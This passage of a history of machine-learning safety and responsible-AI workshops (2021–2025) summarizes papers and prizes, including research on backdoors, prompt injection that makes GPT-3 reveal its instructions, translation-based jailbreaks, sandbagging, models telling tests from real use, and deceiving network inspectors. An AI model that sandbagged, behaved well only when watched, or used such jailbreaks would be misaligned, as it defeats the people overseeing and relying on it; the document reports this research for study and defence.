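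Several of the 28 papers dealt with such trade-offs. Yiqiao Liao and Parinaz Naghizadeh of Ohio State examined what happens when a model learns from past decisions in which people wrongly marked qualified members of a disadvantaged group as unqualified. *Demographic parity* requires a model to accept the same share of every group. *Equalized odds* requires it to make errors at the same rate in every group, separately for qualified and unqualified people. They showed that the biased records undermine equalized odds but not demographic parity, which doesn't depend on knowing who was qualified. They supported the analysis with experiments on three real datasets, two of them about credit.

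In another paper, Maria-Florina Balcan, Avrim Blum, Dravyansh Sharma and Hongyang Zhang studied adversarial examples using a mathematical model in which a small change to an input can move it a long way in the network's internal representation, but only in random directions. They proved that an attacker who can make such changes can defeat any classifier that must always answer. A classifier that may decline to answer can resist the attack if the classes are far enough apart and the representation has enough dimensions.

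Two papers won best paper awards (ICLR, 2022). One, by Shengyuan Hu, Steven Wu and Virginia Smith, presents a federated learning method with a proven limit on the model's error for each demographic group. The other, *ModelNet40-C* by Jiachen Sun and colleagues, tests how well models recognize three-dimensional shapes when the data is damaged in any of 15 realistic ways. The best models did much worse on the damaged data.

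### TSRML and its "first attempt"

The group brought the subject to NeurIPS on 9 December 2022 with the workshop *Trustworthy and Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (TSRML). The organizers were Li, Xiao, Anandkumar, Kolter, Huan Zhang and a newcomer, Linyi Li. The program has 87 posters, more than the two editions of Socially Responsible Machine Learning had combined.

Some of the papers crossed the boundaries that concerned the organizers. Nathalie Baracaldo and colleagues measured how defenses against poisoned training data affect both the security and the bias of the resulting model. Canyu Chen and colleagues studied fair classification when sensitive attributes are partly private. This is difficult because developers usually need those attributes to check for unfairness. Jimmy Di and colleagues described an attack through *machine unlearning*, the removal of someone's data from a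 model after training. The attacker plants harmful data along with other data that hides its effect, and later asks for the data hiding the effect to be removed.

Earlier workshops had already tried to bridge the gap between the security, privacy, fairness, ethics, game theory and machine learning communities, although the organizers wrote that this one "makes the first attempt." In 2020, Papernot's team had set out to bring together experts in machine learning, computer security, data privacy, and fairness and ethics, and the 2021 and 2022 editions of Socially Responsible Machine Learning had named nearly the same communities.

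Game theory was the only new topic on the list, and papers had already used it. At ICLR in April 2022, Kun Jin, Xueru Zhang, Mingyan Liu and others had modeled decisions about people as a game in which applicants may change how they look on paper without becoming better qualified. They proposed rewarding applicants for real improvement.

The sentence seems to be left over from the ICLR 2021 workshop, whose organizers had used almost the same words about security and safety, followed by a nearly identical sentence on preparing practitioners to reduce "the risks of unintended behaviors of sophisticated ML models". Their claim was also doubtful, because the Safe Machine Learning workshop had already put adversarial examples and alignment on one program in 2019.

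TSRML (2022), the workshop's own site, has a more careful statement under "Points of difference". The organizers acknowledge that workshops on adversarial robustness share some of their topics, but say those workshops do not have social responsibility as a central theme. This is a fair comparison with other groups' workshops, but it leaves out the two earlier workshops with "Socially Responsible" in their titles. The NeurIPS selection criteria gave applicants a reason to stress what was new, and the organizers may have meant only that nobody had held such a workshop at NeurIPS.

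### The shared organizers

| Workshop | Organizers | Also organized the previous workshop | Accepted papers | Titles containing "fair" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security and Safety in ML Systems, ICLR 2021 | 7 | – | 50 | 1 |
| Socially Responsible ML, ICML 2021 | 10 | 4: Xinyun Chen, Li, Song, Xie | 25 | 8 |
| Socially Responsible ML, ICLR 2022 | 12 | 6: Anandkumar, Li, Song, Xiao, Xie, Xueru Zhang | 28 | 6 |
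| TSRML, NeurIPS 2022 | 6 | 5: Anandkumar, Kolter, Li, Xiao, Huan Zhang | 87 | 12 |

"Li" in the table is Bo Li. Twenty people filled the 35 places on the four teams. Song and Xie were on the first three teams, and Xiao and Anandkumar on the last three.

These conferences draw thousands of researchers, so overlaps this large are not due to chance. They could still reflect a circle of colleagues who ran several unrelated workshops, but other evidence also suggests that the workshops were connected. Urtasun and Kolter gave talks at the 2021 ICLR workshop before they became organizers. Aleksander Mądry, a professor at MIT, gave invited talks at three of the four workshops. The TSRML organizers also refer to "this workshop series" on their site, although they don't say which earlier workshops they mean.

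Similar wording would be weaker evidence, because calls for papers borrow from each other, as the Safe Machine Learning call had done. In 2021 the ICML organizers complained about well-defined problems with "nice tractability from a mathematical perspective", a phrase from Towards Trustworthy ML, though none of them had been on Papernot's team.

The connection is weakest between the first two workshops. Shafahi, Zhao and Goldstein left, the workshop's title changed completely, and fairness went from one of 50 paper titles to eight of 25. Going by workshop names alone, one would start the series at ICML in July 2021. By the end of 2022, Li was the only one of the original seven organizers left, but at least four organizers had stayed on from each workshop to the next.

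### What "safety" meant

At these workshops, "unsafe" usually meant that an attacker could fool a system, that it leaked personal data, or that it treated some groups worse than others. Less often, it meant that a machine might cause an accident. At ICLR in 2022, for example, Đorđe Žikelić and co-authors trained a controller together with a mathematical certificate proving that the controller will keep a system stable despite random disturbances. After the first workshop, the organizers dropped "safety" from the workshop titles.

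The workshops hardly discussed future AI systems more capable than people. The ICLR 2021 organizers invited papers on "futuristic concerns", and the closest match among the 50 they accepted is probably *Moral Scenarios for Reinforcement Learning Agents*. Its authors include Li, Song, and two organizers of earlier robustness and reliability workshops, Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt. In 2022, the organizers asked for work on the social impact of bias and on explaining and correcting faults in existing models, but did not list futuristic concerns.

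None of the titles at the later workshops resemble those of Safe Machine Learning's papers on reward hacking and hidden incentives. Jin's paper also dealt with gaming, but by people who gamed the algorithm.

Open Philanthropy gave $3,000 for the 2021 ICLR workshop under its program on potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence. The same program had given $3,500 to Towards Trustworthy ML, whose call didn't mention futuristic concerns, so the funding may not explain why the 2021 workshop listed them as a topic. Open Philanthropy more likely funded both workshops because it considered research on attacks and robustness useful for later systems as well, much as Ian Goodfellow had argued in 2017.

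The two research communities still had some contact. Jonathan Uesato and Adrian Weller, both organizers of Safe Machine Learning, co-authored papers at the 2021 ICML workshop. ICML's *Socially Responsible Machine Learning* (2021) also included papers by Marius Hobbhahn, then at the University of Tübingen, and Neel Nanda, then at DeepMind, who both later became known for alignment research. Hobbhahn's paper was about whether machine learning benchmarks should by default measure something that benefits society, and Nanda's was about learning from biased labels of toxic comments.

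### Workshops online

None of the four workshops met in person. ICLR had planned its 2020 workshops for Addis Ababa, and Papernot's team had already sent decisions to authors when the pandemic forced the conference online. The team streamed recorded talks and held a live panel with questions that viewers suggested and voted on. Each poster had its own video room, and an open chat took the place of hallway conversations.

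A year later, the ICLR organizers used GatherTown, a website where visitors move a figure around a map and talk to whoever is nearby. ICLR's *Poster Session #1* (2021) divides the 50 posters between two virtual rooms.

Attendees no longer had to travel, but they had to deal with time zones. ICML's 2021 workshop began before 6 am on the US West Coast. In April 2022, ICLR's program started at 9:20 am on the East Coast and ended with a poster session from 7 to 8 pm, which began at 1 am for authors at ETH Zurich. The TSRML organizers added an unofficial evening meet-up in New York, according to TSRML's *Schedule* (2022).

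Small grants covered more when workshops were online. In 2021 the ICLR organizers spent $1,500 on prizes and gave free conference registrations to 25 authors. If the $3,000 grant covered everything, each registration cost about $60, far less than a flight and a hotel. Open Philanthropy gave $370 for Participatory Approaches to Machine Learning, a virtual workshop at ICML 2020, compared with $6,771 for Machine Learning and Computer Security, a NIPS workshop in 2017. The grants did not all pay for the same things, so they are only a rough guide to the savings.

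Decision deadlines may also have mattered less, because authors who attended from home did not need a visa. TSRML's *Call for Papers* (2022) moves the decision date to 23 October, three days after NeurIPS's deadline.

### Other workshops, 2020 to 2022

Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning returned to ICML in 2020 and 2021. In the same two years, NeurIPS hosted the Cooperative AI workshop, on how AI systems can cooperate with people and with each other. This question matters more as systems act more independently, so the workshop was closer to long-term safety than most of the security workshops.

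ICLR also held a workshop on responsible AI in 2021. *ICLR-21 Workshop on Responsible AI* (2021) invited papers on fairness, explainability, robustness and safety, and on the trade-offs among them. An author could therefore have sent the same paper to this workshop or to Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems.

ICML's workshops overlapped in similar ways that summer. Hendrycks, Croce and five researchers from Tsinghua University and the University of Michigan ran a workshop on adversarial machine learning. AdvML's *A Blessing in Disguise* lists Xie as an invited speaker, and he was also helping to organize Socially Responsible Machine Learning at the same conference. Another ICML workshop applied information theory to fairness, privacy and reliability.

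NeurIPS 2022 had a workshop on trustworthy embodied AI (systems that act through a physical body, such as robots). Hendrycks and others also organized the ML Safety Workshop at the conference, whose scope included alignment.

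## The ML Safety Workshop at NeurIPS 2022 and its prizes

On 9 December 2022, the same day Bo Li's group held TSRML at NeurIPS, five other researchers ran the ML Safety Workshop there. They asked for papers on robustness, monitoring, alignment and systemic safety, and offered $100,000 in prizes. Half of the money was for authors who explained how their work related to existential risk, meaning the risk of human extinction or an equally permanent catastrophe. The four topics came from a paper that three of the organizers had co-written a year earlier.

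### Unsolved Problems in ML Safety

*Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* (2021) defined ML safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". Long-tail risks come from rare events that do great damage. Dan Hendrycks and Jacob Steinhardt of UC Berkeley wrote the paper with Nicholas Carlini of Google and John Schulman of OpenAI.

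They thought researchers should start early. They cited a report for the US Department of Defense which found that about 75 percent of the decisions most critical to a system's safety are made early in its development. The first designers of the internet gave no thought to security, and decades of patches have not fully fixed the problem. Safety methods also need to be tested over time. Kempe's proof of the four color theorem passed peer review, and it was years before someone found the flaw. They also did not expect competition to produce safe systems. Their example was Boeing, which took shortcuts on the 737 MAX to keep pace with competitors, and two crashes killed 346 people.

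*Robustness*, the first of their four problems, means that a system stays reliable under attack or in very unusual situations. A self-driving car has to recognize a stop sign, but it should ignore one printed on a shirt or held upside down by a traffic officer. Like the Towards Trustworthy ML organizers, they complained that most research on attacks allowed only tiny changes to an input.

*Monitoring* means detecting anomalies and misuse, and finding out what a model can do that nobody intended. For example, an attacker could plant a backdoor in a face recognition system so that it lets in anyone wearing a particular piece of jewelry. Monitoring also includes *calibration*, which means that when a model predicts a 70 percent chance of rain, it rains 70 percent of the time. Models can also gain unintended abilities as they get larger. Larger GPT-3 models learned some arithmetic, although nobody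 had trained them to do it. More speculatively, a future system might learn to behave well only while someone is watching. The paper cites as a precedent an experiment in which simulated organisms evolved to "play dead" when they detected that they were being observed.

*Alignment* here means building models that represent and safely pursue human values, which are hard to specify. In the paper's best-known example, an agent in a boat racing game got a high score without finishing the race. It went the wrong way, caught fire and hit other boats. The score was a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in for what the designers wanted.

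*Systemic safety* means using machine learning to reduce risks in the surroundings of AI systems, including the computers they run on and the institutions that control them. Examples include software that detects intruders before they can take over a model and software that helps public officials make better decisions. Hendrycks and colleagues pointed out that nuclear weapons are a dependable technology but were especially unsafe during the Cold War. They called systemic safety "External Safety" in an earlier version of the paper.

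### From three areas to four

The 2019 workshop had divided safety into specification, robustness and assurance. In the new scheme, robustness kept its name, most of specification came under alignment, and most of assurance came under monitoring. Preference learning, for instance, which Krakovna had listed under specification, was now part of alignment. Systemic safety had no counterpart in 2019.

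ML safety was still an area for machine learning research. Hendrycks and colleagues considered policy and governance essential to safe deployment, but left them out because they expected most of their readers to be technical researchers. Jack Clark and Gillian Hadfield's proposal for private regulators did not fit the 2019 scheme and would not have fitted this one much better.

Fairness and privacy became less prominent between 2019 and 2021. In 2019, each was a topic under one of the three headings. In the 2021 paper, fairness is one of several values that a system might learn, and privacy is not among the main research directions.

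The new scheme made it easier for many academics to see their work as safety research. Someone who studies *out-of-distribution detection*, the task of noticing that an input is unlike anything in the training data, might not have thought of it as "assurance". Hendrycks and colleagues named this field as part of monitoring, described what was still unsolved, and explained why a solution would matter more as systems became more powerful. They did the same for calibration and for backdoors, a popular subject at the security workshops. Researchers could take up many of these suggestions without accepting any view about advanced AI. The suggestions on alignment were harder for newcomers to take up. One was to build a system that scores well in the philosophy olympiad, as a first step toward systems that can reason about values.

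The paper also gave a technical reason for keeping the four problems together. It predicted, as Ian Goodfellow had at NIPS in 2017, that an agent would exploit errors in a learned reward function much as an attacker exploits a model's errors, so work on robustness would also help with alignment.

### Organizers and program

NeurIPS's *Workshop on Machine Learning Safety* lists five organizers. All of them had organized related workshops before.

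| Organizer | Earlier workshops |
|---|---|
| Dan Hendrycks | Uncertainty and Robustness in Deep Learning, ICML 2019; the adversarial machine learning workshop at ICML 2021 |
| Victoria Krakovna | Safe Machine Learning, ICLR 2019 |
| Dawn Song | Security and Safety in Machine Learning Systems, ICLR 2021; Socially Responsible Machine Learning, ICML 2021 and ICLR 2022 |
| Jacob Steinhardt | Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild, 2016 and 2017; Aligned Artificial Intelligence, NIPS 2017 |
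| Nicholas Carlini | Towards Trustworthy ML, ICLR 2020 |

Krakovna and Song were the new workshop's links to Safe Machine Learning and to the security workshops. *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* had four authors, and all but Schulman were on the team. In *ML Safety*, Hendrycks names two other team members, Song and Steinhardt, as his doctoral advisers at Berkeley.

The ML Safety Workshop met online. It ran for seven hours from 7 am Pacific time, with six invited talks of half an hour each:

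- Sharon Li on data that differs from the training data
- Bo Li on making models more trustworthy by combining learning with reasoning
- Dorsa Sadigh on aligning robots' representations with those of humans
- David Krueger on why specifications fail
- David Bau on editing what a model knows
- Sam Bowman on "What's the deal with AI safety?"

Judging by their titles, none of the talks was about systemic safety. Bo Li was organizing TSRML that day and, according to TSRML's published schedule, gave her talk during its morning poster session. The ML Safety Workshop closed with a 55-minute panel of the invited speakers.

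The organizers accepted 133 papers, compared with 87 at TSRML and 35 at Safe Machine Learning. NeurIPS does not give the number of submissions, but an acceptance rate in the usual range of 50 to 90 percent would mean there were roughly 150 to 270. All 133 papers were posters, and none had a talk slot. The two poster sessions lasted 90 minutes in total, less than the two-hour minimum that McAllister and Gal's guide recommends, so most posters can't have had much attention on the day.

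NeurIPS published no attendance figure. People who traveled to New Orleans could also meet at an ML safety social on 30 November, which Trustworthy ML Resources' *NeurIPS 2022* lists under the names of Krueger and Orpheus Lummis.

### The papers

About 40 of the 133 titles contain "robust" or some form of "adversarial". By a rough count from the abstracts, around 20 papers deal with human values, reward functions, side effects or other alignment problems. Safe Machine Learning had only five papers on long-term safety and alignment, but they made up almost the same share, about 15 percent. The new scheme, or the money, may have attracted more alignment researchers, but it attracted robustness researchers at least as well.

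Tony Wang, Adam Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, a program that plays Go as well as top professionals, by training an opponent against a fixed copy of it. The opponent won more than 99 percent of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and more than half when KataGo looked far enough ahead to be nearly superhuman. It won by getting KataGo to end the game when the score favored the opponent, and human amateurs beat it easily. The result supports the case for long-tail robustness unusually well, because KataGo's strong average performance had hidden a serious weakness.

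On monitoring, Kevin Wang and colleagues, including Steinhardt, worked out how the language model GPT-2 small identifies the indirect object of a sentence, such as the person who receives a gift. They traced the behavior to 28 of the model's *attention heads*, components that pass information between words, and sorted these into seven groups by function. Their tests supported the explanation but showed gaps in it.

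Joris Guerin and colleagues proposed judging a safety monitor by how many of a model's wrong predictions it catches. Engineers often judge monitors by how well they spot unfamiliar inputs, but a model can handle some unfamiliar inputs correctly and get familiar ones wrong. Guerin's team found that the usual test can give a false impression of safety and fail to identify the best monitor.

Several of the alignment papers reported failures. Lev McKinney, Yawen Duan, Krueger and Gleave studied reward functions learned from preferences. Researchers usually check such a function by looking at the agent trained alongside it. McKinney and colleagues used the finished function to train a new agent from scratch, which failed in some cases. Alicia Parrish, Bowman and colleagues tested *debate*, a proposal in which AI systems argue for opposing answers to help a human judge. Their participants did about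 equally well on hard reading comprehension questions with and without two rounds of arguments. *ML Safety at NeurIPS and Paradigmatic AI Safety MLAISU W49*, a newsletter from the day of the workshop, described this as a setback for debate as an approach to alignment, but added that the issue "goes quite a bit deeper".

Few papers addressed systemic safety. Sharon Lin, Marc Fyrbiak and Christof Paar reviewed how researchers had evaluated more than 100 methods of detecting malware, and recommended common standards. Nikiforos Pittaras built a game for studying how artificial agents betray each other and how others might detect and punish the betrayal.

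Some authors presented at both workshops that day. *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, by Lukas Gosch and colleagues, was the first contributed talk at TSRML and a poster at the ML Safety Workshop. Jimmy Di and colleagues' paper on an attack through machine unlearning was also on both programs. The two workshops were close substitutes, at least for robustness and security researchers.

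Only about a dozen paper titles mention language models. In one of these papers, Fabio Perez and Ian Ribeiro showed that simple handwritten inputs can make GPT-3 abandon its assigned task or reveal its instructions. OpenAI released ChatGPT the week before the workshop, two months after the paper deadline, and within days hundreds of users were posting similar tricks against it.

### The prizes

The organizers set aside $50,000 for the best papers and another $50,000 for X-Risk Analysis Prizes. To win one of the latter, authors had to "adequately explain" how their work related to existential risk from AI. The analysis had to engage with existing arguments for such risks or strategies for reducing them, rather than just state concern. The organizers referred authors to the essay *Open Problems in AI X-Risk*, which related the four problems to existential risk. The deadline was 30 September,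 eight days after the date NeurIPS suggested.

This was a lot of money for a workshop. The organizers of the 2021 ICLR security workshop had spent $1,500 on prizes, and ICLR's ML Evaluation Standards workshop offered $15,000 in awards for authors and reviewers. But large prizes were common in AI safety in 2022. One contest offered $250,000 for tasks on which larger language models do worse than smaller ones. Another offered $625,000 for systems that forecast world events.

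The organizers had to find the money themselves. Neither their announcement nor the workshop's NeurIPS page names a funder or judges, and the NeurIPS page lists no winners. The money most likely came from or through the Center for AI Safety, which works on large-scale risks from AI. Hendrycks became the Center's director after his doctorate, and its next prize competition used the workshop's web domain. This evidence is circumstantial and doesn't show where the Center would have got the money.

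The newsletter gives some idea of what an existential risk analysis could add to a technical paper. Michael Eickenberg, Eugene Belilovsky and Jonathan Marty showed how someone could alter a neural network to mislead people who inspect it using *feature visualization*, which produces pictures of what parts of a network respond to. Their abstract is about a human adversary, but the newsletter's writers added that the result might become relevant if an advanced AI system tried to deceive its creators. A serious analysis would also have to explain how a system could come to do this and whether inspectors could notice it in other ways.

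### Whether it was the first to discuss existential risk

The organizers wrote that, to their knowledge, theirs was the first workshop at a top machine learning conference "to emphasize and explicitly discuss x-risks". Steinhardt and Krakovna had helped organize the earlier workshops most likely to have done so already, so they knew them firsthand.

The topics in the calls from 2016 to 2019 are consistent with the claim. They include value learning, reward hacking and interruptibility, which some researchers study because they worry about human extinction, but not existential risk itself. However, two organizers of the first workshop came from MIRI, and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk sponsored the second. Speakers and participants may well have discussed existential risk, particularly at Aligned Artificial Intelligence in 2017. The claim is therefore plausible for "emphasize"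 but harder to establish for "discuss".

The workshop's description at NeurIPS also lacks this emphasis. The organizers wrote about "long-term and long-tail safety risks" and did not mention existential risk, which they had put at the top of an announcement on forums whose readers were already interested in AI safety. The organizers of Reliable Machine Learning in the Wild had likewise left value learning out of their conference abstracts.

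Only one of the 133 abstracts uses the term "X-risk". In it, Paul de Font-Reaulx argues that advanced systems would probably have aims that change over time, so designers would need to guide how those aims develop as well as choose the right ones at the start. Abstracts are a poor guide to how many authors competed for the analysis prizes, since entrants could discuss existential risk elsewhere in the paper. But someone who browsed the program on the conference site would hardly have noticed that this workshop treated existential risk differently from its predecessors.

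### Paying for an argument

With the analysis prizes, the organizers may have been paying people for statements they did not believe. An author who had finished a paper on adversarial patches, say, could add a page about existential risk with little effort. Shared equally among all 133 accepted papers, $50,000 would come to about $376 each, which is decent pay for a page. The author would not need an original argument, because *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety* already connects adversarial examples to faulty reward functions. If many authors did this, a reader could mistake the added pages for evidence of a growing consensus.

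The requirement to engage with existing arguments is a partial answer. To meet it, authors had to read some of the literature, which most robustness researchers had no other professional reason to do. People can learn an argument without accepting it, and they can criticize it better after trying to apply it to their own work. The organizers also kept the two halves of the prize money separate, so an author with no interest in existential risk could still win a best paper award.

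The reply is weaker if skeptics could not win. The organizers advertised the prize elsewhere as being for papers that discuss how they relate to *reducing* catastrophic or existential risks. An author who read the arguments and found them unconvincing would have had trouble writing such an analysis honestly. The Future Fund, a grant-maker financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran a contest that autumn that handled skepticism better. The fund offered between $15,000 and $1.5 million for work that informed its basic assumptions about the future of AI, and wanted outsiders to scrutinize them.

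How much this matters depends on what the organizers wanted. Paid analyses are nearly worthless for measuring opinion in the field, but the prize was probably worth trying as a way to get academics to read unfamiliar arguments. One could test whether it worked by checking if the people who wrote the analyses kept writing about existential risk without being paid.

### After the workshop

The ML Safety Workshop does not appear to have had a second edition, and funding may have been one reason. FTX collapsed in November 2022, and the newsletter reported that the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another grant-maker, had doubled its money for speculative grants to make up for the loss. But this does not show that the organizers tried to hold another workshop and failed.

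The Center for AI Safety later offered prizes for benchmarks, which are standard tests that let researchers compare methods. The aim was still to reduce existential risk. The Center planned to award between $100,000 and $500,000 in total and accepted entries until August 2023. It also helped to organize ML safety socials at ICML and NeurIPS, each with about 300 researchers, and co-hosted a competition on detecting trojans at NeurIPS 2023.

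The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #28*, its review of 2023, divides the organization's work into research, field-building and advocacy. *AISN #45*, its review of 2024, lists *circuit breakers* first among the research highlights. The Center's researchers developed this technique, which interrupts a model when it begins to produce dangerous output. Participants in a contest with tens of thousands of dollars in prizes needed 20,000 attempts to get past it. NeurIPS accepted the circuit breakers paper in 2024.

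## Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research, 2023 to 2025

Twelve researchers started the Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR) workshops a year after the ML Safety Workshop, to get safety and FATE researchers talking to each other. SoLaR met at NeurIPS in New Orleans on 16 December 2023 and in Vancouver on 14 December 2024. The third edition was in Montreal on 10 October 2025, at the Conference on Language Modeling (COLM), a newer and smaller conference. None of the organizers of SoLaR's NeurIPS editions had run the similarly named Socially Responsible Machine Learning workshops.

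NeurIPS's *Socially Responsible Language Modelling Research (SoLaR)* workshop aimed in 2023 to promote "fairness, equity, accountability, transparency, and safety", which is close to FATE's own name (fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics) with safety added. The 2024 workshop stated its goals more explicitly. It aimed to draw attention to new research directions and to promote collaboration between the AI safety and FATE communities and between technical and policy researchers.

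### Why the two communities were apart

Safety and FATE researchers often study the same models but worry about different harms. Hendrycks and colleagues, for example, put long-term and rare risks first in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*. FATE researchers start with the people a system already affects, and they have their own conference, FAccT. MINT's *What is Sociotechnical AI Safety?* describes a 2024 session there where Andrew Smart and colleagues objected to a purely technical view of AI safety. They considered safety a social, organizational and political problem, and drew on systems engineering and studies of labor.

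Two posts from a research center at Brown University, the Center for Technological Responsibility, Reimagination and Redesign (CNTR), show how strained relations still were in 2025. In CNTR's *We Can’t Lose Focus!* (2025), a researcher describes a talk at COLM about governing the world after artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do whatever people can. The presenter asked people to raise a hand if they thought AI would *not* take over everything important in the economy. Only the researcher raised a hand, and the presenter replied that the talk probably wasn't for them. The researcher objected that, in the meantime, police departments were using biased language models and people were using AI "nudification" apps to exploit victims.

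The other post, CNTR's *Imagining Dystopias* (2025), responds to a talk by Nicholas Carlini, who had co-organized Towards Trustworthy ML and the ML Safety Workshop and now worked at Anthropic. Carlini argued that progress on any one risk from language models helps with the others. He thought that which problems people fear depends on how capable they expect the models to become, and he asked his audience to be willing to change their minds. CNTR replied that this appeal assumes equal support for the communities studying existential risk and present harms. In its view, billionaires fund research on existential risk, while US government cuts fall mainly on the universities and civil society groups that study present harms. The post gives no totals for either side, though it mentions that ten foundations had just announced a $500 million, five-year program to give people a stake in the future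 of AI.

If Carlini is right, the two communities disagree mainly about what the models will be able to do, and evidence can change such forecasts. A one-day workshop can help with that disagreement, but it can do little about CNTR's complaint about money, which would stand even if everyone agreed on the forecast.

### Organizers

| 2023 only | 2023 and 2024 | 2024 only |
|---|---|---|
| Su Lin Blodgett | Usman Anwar | Yejin Choi |
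| Samuel Bowman | Alan Chan | Liwei Jiang |
| Kawin Ethayarajh | Xin Chen | Valentina Pyatkin |
| Jakob Foerster | Yawen Duan | Maarten Sap |
| Roberta Raileanu | Robert Kirk | Abulhair Saparov |
| Laura Ruis | David Krueger | Kayo Yin |

Six of the twelve organizers of 2023 returned in 2024. The 2023 team leaned toward safety. Krueger, of the University of Cambridge, and Bowman, of New York University and Anthropic, had both given talks at the ML Safety Workshop. Blodgett, of Microsoft Research, was the organizer best known for work on bias in language technology. The team also included Foerster, of Oxford, and Raileanu, of Meta.

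The second organizing team was more evenly mixed. Choi, of the University of Washington, and Sap, of Carnegie Mellon, had long studied social norms and bias in language models, and Choi had been an invited speaker at the first workshop. But most of the organizers who stayed on came from the safety community, so the series still depended more on it.

### One list of topics

SoLaR (2024) lists nine technical topics without dividing them into near-term and long-term problems. Security and privacy come first, bias and exclusion second, and "Safety, robustness, and alignment" fourth. The list also includes auditing, interpretability, and applications for social good, such as tools for languages with little written material.

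The organizers cited examples for each topic, and the examples are as varied as the topics. They include a critique of fairness benchmarks, co-written by Blodgett, for bias and a formal analysis of reward hacking, co-written by Krueger, for alignment. For how companies develop and deploy models, the organizers cited a paper on the coloniality of data work in Latin America and another on *structured access*, which means letting people use a model without giving them a copy of it.

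Governance was in a second, sociotechnical track, along with economic effects, risk assessment and the philosophy of alignment. Under a rough guide in the 2024 call for papers, anything suitable for FAccT or for AIES, a conference on AI, ethics and society, was suitable for this track. The track had its own reviewers, so a legal argument was less likely to be judged by someone who expected experiments. But technical researchers were also unlikely to read the argument before the poster session, which made discussion at the workshop more important.

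### New Orleans, 2023

The 2023 program drew on both communities. Deborah Raji spoke about evaluating real-world harms, and Diyi Yang about language models and culture. Andy Zou spoke about universal *jailbreaks*, inputs that bypass the safety training of many different models, and Owain Evans asked whether models can reason without writing out their steps. Choi discussed privacy and conflicting values, and the economist Anton Korinek discussed economic disruption. Sara Hooker moderated a panel with David Bau, Roger Grosse, Vinodkumar Prabhakaran and Stella Biderman. Bau had spoken at the ML Safety Workshop, and Prabhakaran had co-written a paper for SoLaR on analyzing how training data represents people.

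The best paper, by Zheng-Xin Yong, Cristina Menghini and Stephen Bach, could have come from either community. They translated harmful English requests into languages with little training text, and GPT-4 gave usable help with 79 percent of them. Poor coverage of these languages had previously harmed mainly the people who speak them. Yong and colleagues pointed out that it had become a risk to everyone, because anyone can use a free translation tool to get around a model's safeguards.

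NeurIPS lists 60 accepted papers for the 2023 workshop, and about ten of them are on social bias, stereotypes or fairness. Messi Lee, Calvin Lai and Jacob Montgomery found that ChatGPT's texts about African, Asian and Hispanic Americans were more alike than its texts about White Americans. Catarina Belém and colleagues tested more than 20 models on sentences without words strongly associated with gender. Every model still clearly favored one gender in about 60 to 95 percent of the sentences.

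Rudolf Laine, Alexander Meinke and Evans tested whether models know facts about their own situation, such as whether an input comes from a test or from real use. Only the most capable models did better than chance. A model that can tell tests from real use could behave well only in tests, a concern Hendrycks and colleagues had raised in 2021. James Campbell, Phillip Guo and Richard Ren instructed a version of Llama 2 to lie, then looked for the parts of the network involved. Changing 46 attention heads, less than 1 percent of the total, could make the model honest again.

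Some papers addressed questions that the communities share. Companies train chatbots on people's judgments of which answer is better, and those people have different values. Anand Siththaranjan, Cassidy Laidlaw and Dylan Hadfield-Menell proved that standard methods combine these judgments as the *Borda count* does, a voting rule that gives an option points for each rival it beats. The rule ignores how strongly people feel, so the result can differ greatly from the option with the highest average benefit. It also gives people a reason to misreport their preferences. This technical fault in alignment training directly affects whose preferences count.

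Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues compared the word "alignment" to an *empty signifier*, a term that different people fill with different meanings. They proposed that researchers state which behaviors they consider important, how they define those behaviors, and who gets to decide.

### Vancouver, 2024

The second workshop had 71 accepted papers. NeurIPS gives no submission totals for either year. At usual workshop acceptance rates, the workshop would have received about 65 to 120 submissions in 2023 and 80 to 140 in 2024.

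Safety was more prominent in the 2024 papers. Judging by the titles, about 18 were on jailbreaks, deception, dangerous capabilities or similar subjects, compared with eight on bias, stereotypes or fairness. Teun van der Weij and Felix Hofstätter co-wrote all three 2024 papers on *sandbagging*, in which a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. FATE subjects included stigma in Spanish and Japanese, gender bias in job interview answers, and the use of generative AI in journalism. At least six papers were on law or policy, including who should be liable for what an AI agent does.

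The invited talks were more balanced than the papers. SoLaR lists talks by Been Kim on interpretability, Zico Kolter on robustness, Rida Qadri on designing AI for a culturally rich world, Peter Henderson on law, and Hannah Rose Kirk on two randomized trials inside the UK government. Kolter had helped organize TSRML two years earlier.

The schedule may have kept some fairness researchers from attending SoLaR. According to NeurIPS (2024), workshops on algorithmic fairness and on pluralistic alignment (alignment with conflicting values) both began 15 minutes before SoLaR on the same day. Sap helped organize both SoLaR and the pluralistic alignment workshop.

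The organizers devoted the panel to whether it is socially responsible to keep pursuing more capable, more general language models. Foerster moderated, and the panelists were Yoshua Bengio, Margaret Mitchell and Jeff Clune. Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, has warned that people could lose control of advanced AI. Mitchell co-wrote *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 critique of ever larger language models that the organizers cited in their call. Clune's research aims at more general AI.

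This was a good question for a mixed audience because the two communities do not split neatly into opposing sides. A safety researcher might oppose the pursuit of AGI because nobody knows how to control it, and a FATE researcher because it harms workers and the people whose data it uses. They could favor the same policy without agreeing on a forecast. In *NeurIPS 2024 Wrapped* (2024), an episode of the podcast muckrAIkers recorded the following week, the hosts called the discussion "a spicy SoLaR panel" and spent about 17 minutes on it.

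### The move to COLM

The organizers gave no public reason for moving to COLM. The most obvious one is the subject, since COLM's attendees work on language models. COLM's second conference, in 2025, drew over a thousand people, while NeurIPS drew more than 15,000 in 2024.

COLM's *Call for Workshops* (2025) set a proposal deadline of 14 April and a decision date of 8 May, three weeks before NeurIPS's proposal deadline of 30 May, so a rejection by NeurIPS that year cannot explain SoLaR's move to COLM. The organizers may still have expected more competition at NeurIPS. COLM had room for only eight to ten workshops, but it favored those that build new communities over those on topics already well represented at the conference, which suited SoLaR's purpose.

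COLM also asked organizers of returning workshops to include a "post-mortem" in their proposals, covering attendance and what had gone well. SoLaR's proposal may therefore be better evidence of how the first two editions went than any public program.

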